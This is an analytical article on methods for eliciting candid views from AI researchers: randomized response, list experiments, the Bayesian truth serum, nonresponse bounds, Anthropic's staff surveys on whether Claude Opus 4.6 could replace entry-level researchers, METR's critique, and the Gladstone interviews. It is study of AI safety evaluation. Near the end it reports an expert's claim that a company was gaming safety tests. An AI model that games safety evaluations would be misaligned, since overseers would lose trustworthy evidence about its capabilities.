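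Anyone in the second group who reports a count of 5 reveals that she wants a stop. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reproduces results from a Kenyan survey about vote buying in which 20 people revealed their answers this way. A count of 0 reveals that a person doesn't want a stop, which matters if her colleagues do. Organizers of surveys about stigmatized behavior can often ignore one of these two risks, but AI researchers may have reason to hide either answer.

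Organizers can make extreme counts rarer by choosing harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person, but the counts must still vary to protect anyone. Suppose the four harmless statements are "I joined before 2025," "I joined in 2025 or later," "I have a doctorate" and "I have no doctorate." Everyone's count is then 2, and anyone in the second group who reports 3 reveals that she wants a stop. Varied counts prevent this, but they also make the estimate noisy.

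For two groups of equal size, Blair and colleagues give the variance as

[T(1 − T) + 4V + 4C] / (n − 1),

where V is the variance of the harmless count and C is its covariance with the sensitive answer. Across the experiments they collected, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. With those values and a true share of 30 percent, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Respondents | Direct question | Randomized response (p = 0.75) | List experiment |
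|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 18.3 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

A list experiment would need about 1,325 respondents to get a standard error of 5 percentage points, but the field has only about 1,100 people.

Better designs can make the estimates somewhat more precise. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, and the sensitive statement appears on one list for half of the respondents and on the other for the rest. This roughly halves the variance, which would bring the standard error for 44 people down to about 20 points. Organizers can also ask everyone directly and use the list only for those who say no, which reduced the variance by 12 to 50 percent in earlier applications.

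### How much the methods change answers

Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. The direct questions gave figures 3.5 points lower on average where researchers expected people to hide something, according to the article's *Errata*, and 12 points higher where they expected people to exaggerate.

The bias differed greatly between topics. Direct questions overstated support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points and understated vote buying by about 8. The researchers were surprised to find almost no bias in questions about racial, religious or sexual prejudice.

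The authoritarian case resembles Ruth's in that respondents worry a powerful organization will learn what they said, though an AI company can't imprison its critics. Blair and colleagues argue that a sensitive question produces bias only if a respondent has some person or group in mind, thinks they could learn or guess her answer, believes they prefer a particular answer, and expects bad consequences for giving a different one. All four conditions could hold for Ruth and her manager when the question is about larger models. When the question is about AI in general, she may not know which answer he prefers.

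Comparing a list with a direct question measures only the net effect of misreporting. Suppose 10 percent of staff want a stop but deny it to please their managers, and another 10 percent don't want one but say they do to agree with their friends. If the list worked perfectly, both methods would give the same figure, even though a fifth of the staff had answered the direct question falsely.

Stronger evidence comes from studies in which researchers already knew the truth about each respondent. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) combined six such studies. On average, 38 percent of answers were wrong under randomized response, compared with 49 percent under other methods. But face-to-face interviews did better than randomized response in two of the five studies that used both. Everyone in the six studies had done what they were asked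 about, so the studies could detect false denials but not false confessions.

*A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* (van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, 1998), one of the six studies, tested people whom the Dutch authorities had already caught committing benefit fraud. The researchers kept this from the interviewers. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues report that 75 percent denied the fraud face to face and 81 percent denied it on a computer, compared with 54 and 51 percent under two versions of randomized response. The method greatly reduced denials, but an organizer who trusted its estimate would still have missed about half of the fraud.

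Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also analyzed 32 studies in which the answers couldn't be checked against the truth. They assumed that higher figures for embarrassing behavior were more accurate. By that standard, randomized response did better on about three quarters of the questions, and its advantage grew as topics became more sensitive. The assumption makes sense for shoplifting, but not for a question about stopping AI development, where some people might want to inflate the result.

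A more recent review, *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), is less favorable. In studies that checked answers against individual records, randomized response performed poorly in many settings and sometimes produced impossible negative estimates. The review identifies only two list experiments with such checks, and both were less accurate than direct questions. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18 percent of apparent admissions were false, compared with 5 percent under direct questioning. In the other, on voting, some people seem to have given a plausible count without working through the list.

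Bursztyn and colleagues attribute these failures partly to confusion. The elaborate procedure can also alert people that a question is dangerous. Bursztyn and colleagues cite experiments in which at least 79 percent of respondents said they completely understood randomized response, but fewer than 23 percent trusted it to keep them anonymous.

### Bayesian truth serum

Randomized response and list experiments make honesty less risky. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, is a scoring rule meant to make honesty pay. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Her score has two parts:

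- Information score = ln(actual share giving her answer ÷ average predicted share for that answer)
- Prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(her predicted share ÷ actual share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. The information score rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is highest, at zero, when a respondent's prediction is exactly right. The organizers multiply the prediction score by a positive constant and add it to the information score.

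Rewarding surprisingly common answers encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Suppose staff who want a stop predict that 35 percent will say "yes", and everyone else predicts 15 percent. Ruth, who wants a stop, thinks most of her colleagues underestimate how common her view is, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. A colleague who doesn't want a stop expects "no" to be surprisingly common.

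| Share who say yes | Information score for yes | Information score for no |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, as the colleague expects | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| 30%, the actual result | +0.44 | −0.11 |
| 35%, as Ruth expects | +0.55 | −0.17 |

Each of them expects to score higher by telling the truth. The colleague ends up with the lower score, but he couldn't have known that when he answered.

Prelec's proof assumes a very large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and whose beliefs then differ only because each member learns her own opinion. It also assumes that people want to maximize their expected score. Under those conditions, honesty is the best choice for someone who expects everyone else to be honest.

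Most of these assumptions would fit AI safety researchers poorly. They belong to schools of thought with different ideas about what their peers believe. If last year's survey found that 30 percent wanted a stop, everyone may predict 30 percent regardless of their own view, and the score will hardly distinguish between the answers. A researcher who wants to frighten legislators also cares about more than her score.

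Prelec tried the method with Leslie John and George Loewenstein in a survey of academic psychologists, published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 people at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. The anonymous questionnaire asked whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The researchers promised every respondent a donation to charity. They told one group, but not the control group, that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation, and gave that group a link to Prelec's article without explaining the formula.

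| Practice | Admitted by control group | Admitted by truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The two middle differences remained statistically significant after correcting for testing ten practices. The difference for falsifying data was proportionally the largest, but few people admitted to it and the result could be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of telling people that honesty mattered.

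The psychologists surveyed also guessed how many psychologists had engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it. An AI survey could borrow both questions. Suppose 12 percent of AI company staff say they want a stop, and respondents guess on average that 40 percent of those who want one would admit it. Dividing 12 percent by 0.4 gives an estimate that 30 percent want a stop. The psychologists' study combined this kind of calculation with the admissions and the direct guesses, and estimated that 9 percent had falsified data, about five times the share who admitted it. That estimate depends heavily on respondents' guesses about their colleagues, which may be wrong.

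Wording can matter much more than incentives. In 2016 Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz surveyed German psychologists with reworded questions and a different definition of prevalence. Their estimate for the practice in the table's first row was under 10 percent.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognized various items. It is much easier to be honest about that than about whether one's employer should abandon its main project. Ruth might not accept even a tiny risk of dismissal to increase a small donation.

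### Using these methods with AI researchers

AI Impacts, Bensinger and the organizers of the February 2026 summit all asked researchers for their probabilities directly. That was probably the right choice, given how few AI safety researchers there are.

Surveying everyone at a company doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. If all 40 people on a safety team answer a direct question, there is no sampling error, but if they all use Ruth's two coins, the coin flips alone leave a standard error of about 14 points. An organizer also can't run both methods on a small group to find out how many people are lying. Blair and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,000 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 16-point bias by comparing a list experiment with a direct question.

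Indirect methods also give more influence to anyone who answers strategically. With 44 respondents, a person who changes a direct answer from no to yes raises the result by 2.3 points. Under randomized response with p at 0.75, the same change raises it by 4.5 points, because the formula doubles every difference. In a list experiment, one of the 22 people shown the extra statement could raise the estimate by almost 14 points by reporting 5 instead of 2, and nobody could prove that the answer was a lie.

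Many AI researchers would understand these procedures, which should reduce the confusion that spoiled some earlier studies. Technology companies already use forms of randomized response, under the name local differential privacy, to collect statistics from people's devices. But technically skilled respondents can also work out that if their yes leaked, the probability that they want a stop would rise to 56 percent. They can also work out how to push the result in the direction they favor.

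Questions about p(doom) need a different design because the answer is a number. Warner suggested dividing a scale into classes and asking a separate randomized question about each. Organizers could use ranges such as 0 to 5 percent and 5 to 20 percent, but the estimate for each range would have a large error, and the estimated shares might not add up to 100 percent. Each extra answer would also reveal more about the respondent. Asking one question, such as whether her p(doom) is above 10 percent, would be simpler.

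Another option is for each respondent to add a random number between −50 and 50 to her p(doom) and report only the total. The random numbers average out to about zero across the group, so the organizers can estimate the mean. If candid answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for 44 people is 5.8 points, compared with 3.8 for a direct question. This method loses much less precision than one that uses yes-or-no answers. But a researcher whose p(doom) is 2 percent and who draws −49 has to report −47, which reveals that her estimate is at most 3 percent. The organizers also lose the median, which is less affected by exaggerated answers than the mean is.

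The Bayesian truth serum requires respondents to predict their colleagues' answers, and at a single company those predictions may draw on confidential discussions. Organizers can reduce this problem by asking respondents to make predictions about the whole field instead. The predictions are useful even without the method's scoring rule, because they show whether researchers misjudge what their peers believe.

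Randomized response makes most sense for a single yes-or-no question in a survey of several hundred people, when a leak could get someone fired. Blair and colleagues note that protecting respondents can justify a loss of precision even if the method doesn't make anyone more honest. For one company's safety team, a direct question in an anonymous survey that collects few personal details will usually give a more accurate result.

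## Handling surveys whose answers affect the respondent's employer

Companies sometimes survey their own staff to help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, so respondents know their answers could change what their employer has to do. In February 2026 Anthropic based a judgment about a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on the answers of 16 of its technical staff.

### The survey of 16 staff

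When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had tested earlier models on fixed programming and research tasks, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the results to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained in the system card, the technical document released with the model, that it therefore relied mainly on a staff survey to make its decision.

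The survey asked whether the model could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out long tasks). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the last five directly. Several had also given answers that seemed to conflict with their first ones, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16. Yet elsewhere in the card, it wrote that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful tools.

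Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) cited the survey in arguing that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low." Its summary said that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but left out the participants' first answers.

Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many people would have to say yes, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many yeses across most or all of its technical teams. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, and the chief executive made the final decision. They concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and released it under ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels. The system card called the case for this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model."

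Deciding that the model had crossed the threshold would have changed little. A model past the threshold needed ASL-3 security, which this one already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for Opus 4.6. Respondents may not have realized this, since the survey's title mentioned ASL-4.

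### METR's objections

In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the survey. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied mainly on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the publicly available model had automated a dangerous field of research.

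| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "Unlikely," defined as below 50% | It can't separate a tiny risk from a large one | Significant |
| Staff judged AI's effect on their own work | Earlier studies suggest that people judge this badly | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | The published result was inaccurate | Significant |
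| Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied more risk | They may have felt pressure to lower their answers | Minor |
| The title and headings presented the survey as a way to rule out ASL-4 | The framing may have encouraged "no" | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | The result is weak evidence | Minor |

The coarse scale could hide serious concern. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have ticked "Unlikely," and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people enter any percentage.

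The small sample matters too, although METR rated it a minor problem. If the 16 had been a random sample of a large staff, five yeses would be compatible with 11 to 59 percent of staff agreeing, and zero yeses with up to 21 percent. The sample wasn't random. Anthropic chose people from a range of roles because surveying only the heaviest users of its models could exaggerate how much work the models automate, but people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

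The missing answer came from one of the five people Anthropic had contacted. This person never directly said that the model fell short, but Anthropic told METR that the person was "clearly answering something different." METR thought an accurate summary would report 15 people below 50 percent after follow-up and one who hadn't directly answered.

METR expected Anthropic to respond by making two corrections to its report. These would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest," which the survey had used to describe the improvements in scaffolding but the report had dropped. METR wrote an updated review that assumed both corrections, withdrew the two related objections and kept its other criticisms. METR (2026) published both versions in May and recommended that readers use the original review.

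### Anthropic's later surveys

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened in February, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

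| Survey | People asked | Replacement already possible | Possible within three months | Result Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0 of 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 18 | 1 | 4 | 1 already, 4 within three months |

Five people in each group initially gave an answer that pointed towards replacement, so the first answers don't show that staff became much more impressed between February and April. A reader who saw only the reported results could think that they did.

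The survey was also less important to the April decision. A model would cross Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic based its decision that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched their work. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment. The officer presumably heard from many more than 18 people, but outsiders can't count their answers or check how he weighed them.

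Anthropic called the survey results "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong test, and a reader clarified his point by noting that the results were also consistent with the model being a drop-in replacement.

Anthropic used a larger survey in a 2026 post about AI speeding up its own development. It polled 130 research staff, according to The State of AI. By the August risk report, the main question was how much faster research was moving. Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and had become less confident in that assessment, according to an article on Webull. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already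 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Error, wording and deliberate shading

Staff may misjudge what a model can do, be influenced by a question's wording, or deliberately misreport what they think. The evidence is strongest for honest error. METR (2026) cites an earlier trial in which experienced programmers took 20 percent longer to finish tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. METR has repeatedly warned that people's impressions of how much AI helps them can differ from its measured effect. In a survey it published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier findings.

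Anthropic's survey also shows signs of error. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent. Some of that range may be real, since people do different jobs, but the five respondents who answered yes gave contradictory answers, which suggests that at least some of them misunderstood the question. If Anthropic's staff overestimate AI as other people have, their honest errors would produce too many yes answers, so such errors don't support the suspicion that staff understated the model's abilities.

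The survey's leading wording would push staff the other way, toward reassuring answers. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 "out or in," and the table with the most important question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this effect plausible, but nobody has measured it.

It is also unclear why answers changed after Anthropic contacted respondents. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or respondents may not have wanted to argue. METR had no reason to think that anyone had faced strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

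No published evidence shows that any respondent deliberately shaded an answer, and METR didn't accuse anyone of doing so. The possibility remains conjecture.

### What a respondent could gain by shading

Suppose Ruth's company surveys 16 staff and will delay a release if at least five say that the model can probably replace an entry-level researcher. Ruth thinks each of her 15 colleagues has a 30 percent chance of saying yes. Her answer decides the matter if exactly four of them do:

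15!/(4! × 11!) × 0.3⁴ × 0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.22

Her answer therefore has about a 22 percent chance of deciding whether the company delays the release. In a survey of 160 people with a cutoff of 50, the chance would be about 7 percent. Strategic responding is much more tempting here than in a published survey of the whole field, where one answer has far less influence.

If Ruth privately puts the chance of replacement at 60 percent, her candid answer is yes. She may say no because she wants the release to go ahead, because she fears for her shares and career if people blame her for a delay, or because she sincerely believes the world is safer if her company stays ahead of its rivals. A junior researcher has another reason to say no, because a yes implies that a model could soon do her job.

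A colleague who wants the delay has the opposite incentive. He may privately put the chance at 30 percent but say yes because he thinks the company's safeguards are inadequate. He may also exaggerate the risk to offset others he expects to understate it. But he has some reason for restraint, because managers may stop listening if he raises the alarm about every model.

If a company questions only the people who say yes, the colleague has to defend a number he doesn't believe, which may deter him from exaggerating. Ruth can understate the risk by saying no, and nobody will ask her to explain. If she candidly says yes, she faces the same questioning as her colleague. The company will therefore catch exaggeration more often than understatement, even if the person asking the questions is fair.

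Anthropic's survey had no cutoff, so its respondents couldn't have calculated their influence in this way. They could still guess that a yes would make it harder to rule out the threshold. An organizer can ask a separate question, such as "Should the company delay this release, whatever the model can do?" Someone who wants a delay can then say so directly and has less need to misreport the model's abilities.

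### Remedies and their limits

An outside organization can collect the answers and use the anonymity procedures described earlier so that managers never see who said what. But the company may still control what the public learns. In autumn 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

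Outside organizations also need companies to keep cooperating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each withdraw without METR announcing it. METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

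Fixing the questions, the participants and the decision rule in advance stops a company from choosing a convenient interpretation after it sees the answers. But if the company publishes the cutoff, strategic respondents know how many votes they need. The company could instead give the cutoff to the outside organization beforehand and reveal it after the survey closes. Fixed questions can also become outdated quickly, as Anthropic's did when it changed its threshold.

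The organizer can test whether the framing affects answers by giving a random half of respondents a neutral title. This needs a fairly large survey, because with 130 people and about 30 percent saying yes, the two halves would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

Organizers should publish first answers beside any revised ones, and follow up with everyone or with a random selection of both those who said yes and those who said no. Suppose two of the 11 Anthropic respondents who said no had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, and would have said yes once someone explained it. If all five who said yes changed their answers when questioned, following up only with them would leave no yeses, while following up with everyone would leave two. First answers aren't automatically better, since some respondents do misread the question,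 but readers need both sets to judge how much the follow-up affected the result.

One respondent can slant an opinion more easily than a record of what people do. Anthropic has used interviews and data on how employees use its coding tool, Claude Code, alongside a staff survey in which employees reported a 50 percent productivity boost. According to The State of AI, Anthropic also found that the daily amount of code merged by its typical engineer grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

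Coding is only part of research. If coding is half the work of a project, making it instant can at most double the number of projects a researcher finishes. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate research productivity from the eightfold figure, but noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

Experiments could measure the effect of AI tools more directly by having people do some tasks with them and some without. METR began a new trial of this kind in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore probably underestimated how much the tools help, since the developers who declined may be the ones who benefit most.

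## Testing whether private answers differ from public statements

METR's trial compared tasks done with and without AI tools. A sound test of candor could similarly compare answers from the same researchers to the same question on the same date, in two settings that differ only in who can see the answer. Nobody appears to have published such a test with AI safety researchers. Claims that they say one thing in private and another in public rest on weaker comparisons.

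### What a sound test needs

Suppose Ruth says on a podcast in March that AI could go badly wrong, and in October puts the chance at 20 percent on an anonymous form. She may have hidden her estimate in March or raised it since, or the host may never have asked for a number. If her manager had been the guest instead, we could infer even less from the difference, since he and Ruth could both be candid and disagree.

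Suppose Ruth and her four colleagues from the earlier example each give a p(doom) twice in one week, once on an anonymous form and once for a web page that shows their names. On the form they write 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, a mean of 15.4 percent. If Ruth lowers her answer from 20 to 8 percent for the web page and no one else changes theirs, the mean falls to 13 percent.

The organizers can calculate the average change per person without knowing which anonymous answer is Ruth's, because it equals the difference between the two means. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the colleague who wrote 40 gives 52 on the web page to raise alarm, the mean is 15.4 in both settings, although two of the five have misstated their views. The organizers could detect this by comparing the two full lists, but they shouldn't publish both for such a small group, because a reader could match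 most of the answers and guess that Ruth wrote 20.

Someone who has just answered in private may want to be consistent in public, so half the group should answer in private first and the other half in public first. Organizers can avoid asking anyone twice by randomly assigning each person to one setting, but this takes far more respondents. With 44 people and a standard deviation of 25 points, the two halves' average answers would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

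People who refuse to be named would drop out of the group assigned to answer publicly, leaving it bolder than the private group. To address this, the organizers could assign people to groups only after everyone has agreed to accept either one. But the most fearful people would then never join, so the test would underestimate how much an audience affects answers.

A simpler version asks two questions on one anonymous form: "What is your estimate?" and "What would you say if your name and employer appeared beside it?" Nobody has to risk answering publicly, and both answers come from the same person on the same day. The second answer is only a prediction, though, and respondents may overestimate or underestimate how candid they would be in public.

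Even a perfect test would show only that respondents answer differently when they have an audience. The organizers would still need other evidence to decide which answer was candid.

### Bensinger's 2021 survey

Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran one of the earliest confidential surveys of people working on long-term AI risk, in May 2021. He invited about 117 people, and 44 answered. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) shared the survey within their organizations. The 117 is an estimate, partly because Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, posted the invitation in an 85-person chat channel and had to guess how many members qualified.

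Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. They differed in the cause:

| Cause of the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does too little technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

Naming an employer was optional, and 27 people did so. Bensinger published the individual answers without names, along with a chart that marked each person's employer by color, but he gave no average for each employer. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* lists some overlapping answers, which show that at least five people at FHI answered about 10 percent to the first question. An OpenAI safety researcher gave 25 and 30 percent. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer, although some of its staff may have answered without naming one.

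The survey can't show whether private answers differ from public ones, because Bensinger didn't collect public answers to the same questions from the same people. He also saw the confidential answers himself, and he warned that knowing he considered the risk high might have influenced respondents. MIRI's own staff were only slightly overrepresented, at 15 percent of those invited and 19 percent of those who named an employer.

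His forecast is a rough substitute for the missing public answers. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim close to the survey's first question. In the survey, 19 safety and strategy researchers named one of those employers, and 11 of them (58 percent) gave an answer above 10 percent. Of the 15 who did technical safety research, 10 gave an answer above 10 percent.

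A well-connected insider had therefore expected more worry than his colleagues reported confidentially. If researchers had been hiding their fears in ordinary conversation, he should have been more likely to underestimate their worry. But the forecast was four years old by then, Bensinger thought the field had changed since, and nineteen people are too few to settle the question.

Bensinger asked forum readers for forecasts too. In *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), he described the method several days before releasing the results. Readers could enter their own answers to both questions and guess the respondents' means and medians, but he thought it would be more useful for them to sketch the whole distribution, or the range of views at MIRI.

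Such guesses can help test candor. Readers know researchers' views mainly from their public statements, so if most readers guess far too low, researchers may be more worried than they sound in public. Readers can also guess wrong because they misunderstand the question. One reader said Bensinger's clarifying note had completely changed how they read the first question, so they recorded 50 percent.

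Respondents had the same difficulty. One gave 50 percent for the second question but added that a narrower reading would make it about 15. Another gave 56 but would have said 38 if they had taken the wording literally. A researcher who is hiding nothing could therefore give public and private numbers 20 or 30 points apart solely because of how she understood two differently worded questions.

One reader asked whether the people who gave the highest answers had meant them, or might have estimated how bad things would be if safety research fell short instead of how likely that was. Another commenter knew at least one person in the field who sincerely held such a high estimate, and expected that the respondents were sincere too.

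Respondents' comments support this. The person who answered 98 and 96 percent explained why the second number was lower, and said it might drop to 85 if the question didn't count deployers who didn't care what happened. Someone who had misread the question or picked a number to shock people would be less likely to work through an alternative reading. People with high estimates also left more comments, so there is more evidence of sincerity for the alarming answers than for the reassuring ones.

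### What silence could hide

Of the 117 people Bensinger invited, 44 answered and 73 didn't. Suppose half of the 44 respondents hold a view, such as that their employer is reckless. The share among all 117 could then be anywhere from 19 percent (22/117), if none of the 73 nonrespondents hold that view, to 81 percent (95/117), if all of them do.

In general, if a share r of those invited respond and a share p of the respondents hold the view, the share among everyone invited lies between

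rp and rp + (1 − r).

The width of the range is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't respond. Here that is 62 percentage points, and it would be the same even if all 44 answers were candid.

The median is even less certain, because more than half of the people invited didn't answer, and their answers could have put it anywhere. The median for the whole group would be 0 if all 73 of them had written 0, and 100 if they had all written 100. Bensinger's medians of 20 and 30 percent describe the 44 people who answered, and extending them to the whole group requires an assumption about how the other 73 would have answered.

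| Assumption about the 73 who didn't answer | Share of all 117 who hold the view |
|---|---|
| None | 19–81% |
| Their share is within 20 points of the respondents' | 38–62% |
| People with the view were no more likely to answer than others | 50–81% |
| People with the view were half as likely to answer | 67% |
| People with the view were twice as likely to answer | 33% |
| They hold the view as often as respondents do | 50% |

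Survey reports often rely on the last assumption without stating it. It is reasonable if people didn't answer because they were busy or missed the email, since neither has much to do with what they think of their employer. It is less reasonable if they feared exposure, because a researcher who thinks her company is reckless has more to lose from a leak than one who admires it, and so is less likely to answer. That favors the third and fourth rows. On the other hand, people worried about AI may be more willing to take part in a survey about AI risk, which favors the fifth. Since the effect could run either way, an organizer who assumes one direction has to argue for it.

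Fear also undermines two common corrections for nonresponse. Some analysts treat people who respond late, after several reminders, as stand-ins for those who never respond. That works if both groups are just busy, but reminders don't make frightened people less afraid. Others weight the answers so that each employer counts in proportion to the number of its staff who were invited. This assumes that respondents at a company resemble their silent colleagues, which is most doubtful where staff are most afraid. This weighting also can't be done for DeepMind in Bensinger's survey, because no respondent identified themselves as working there.

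AI Impacts has tried harder than most to rule out bias from nonresponse. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 percent took part. Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, a view held by half of the respondents could be held by anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent of those invited. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, calculates a worst case, but only for people who began the survey. About 5 percent of them dropped out, and about 5 percent of the rest skipped a question on extinction. Even if all of those people were the least worried, the median answers would still be 5 percent.

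Grace relies on other evidence about the people who never began the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients couldn't have stayed away because of questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of very advanced AI had little reason to join because of that topic, and their median was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's. This is a good argument that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the result.

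The argument doesn't apply well to safety researchers. All of them have thought about the subject, many would recognize the organizers, and a vague invitation can't reassure someone who fears her employer will see her answers.

Organizers can ask people why they declined. Grace included a link for this in 2024, but only 12 people used it out of tens of thousands. Two of the 12 said that one of their reasons was to prevent harm they expected from such research. A survey of safety researchers could add "I was worried that someone would identify me" to the list of reasons.

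A better method is to choose some of the nonrespondents at random and try hard to get answers from them, if possible with stronger protection than the first invitation offered. Suppose Bensinger had picked 24 of the 73 nonrespondents, persuaded 18 to answer, and found that nine held the view. Depending on the six who still hadn't answered, between 9 and 15 of the 24 would hold it, and the range for all 117 would shrink to 42–58 percent, before accounting for sampling error. Eighteen more answers from volunteers would have helped much less, because people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

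### The Gladstone interviews

Interviewers can reach people who would ignore a questionnaire. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI, wrote *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) for the State Department under a $250,000 contract. The report draws on conversations with more than 200 people over 13 months, including "formal and informal contacts" at frontier AI companies.

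*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that quoted AI company staff's worries without naming them or their employers. One person thought their company was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their company couldn't contain a system with human-level abilities, although it expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately judged their company's security too weak to stop a skilled attacker from stealing its models. An expert with direct knowledge of one company believed it was gaming safety tests.

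Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they did. If he is right, they stayed quiet partly to protect their ability to make their companies safer.

Harris and colleagues wrote that company leaders and staff had publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI, and cited the 2023 statement on extinction. The interviews went further than those statements by questioning whether particular companies were taking enough care. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Perrigo's request for comment, so his article doesn't include their answers to the complaints.

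Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that Gladstone asked experts at frontier companies how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. They privately gave estimates from 4 to 20 percent, which Gladstone called informal and probably subject to significant bias. These estimates can't be compared with the p(doom) figures that researchers give in public, although they look similar, because Gladstone's question covered a single year and a wider range of disasters.

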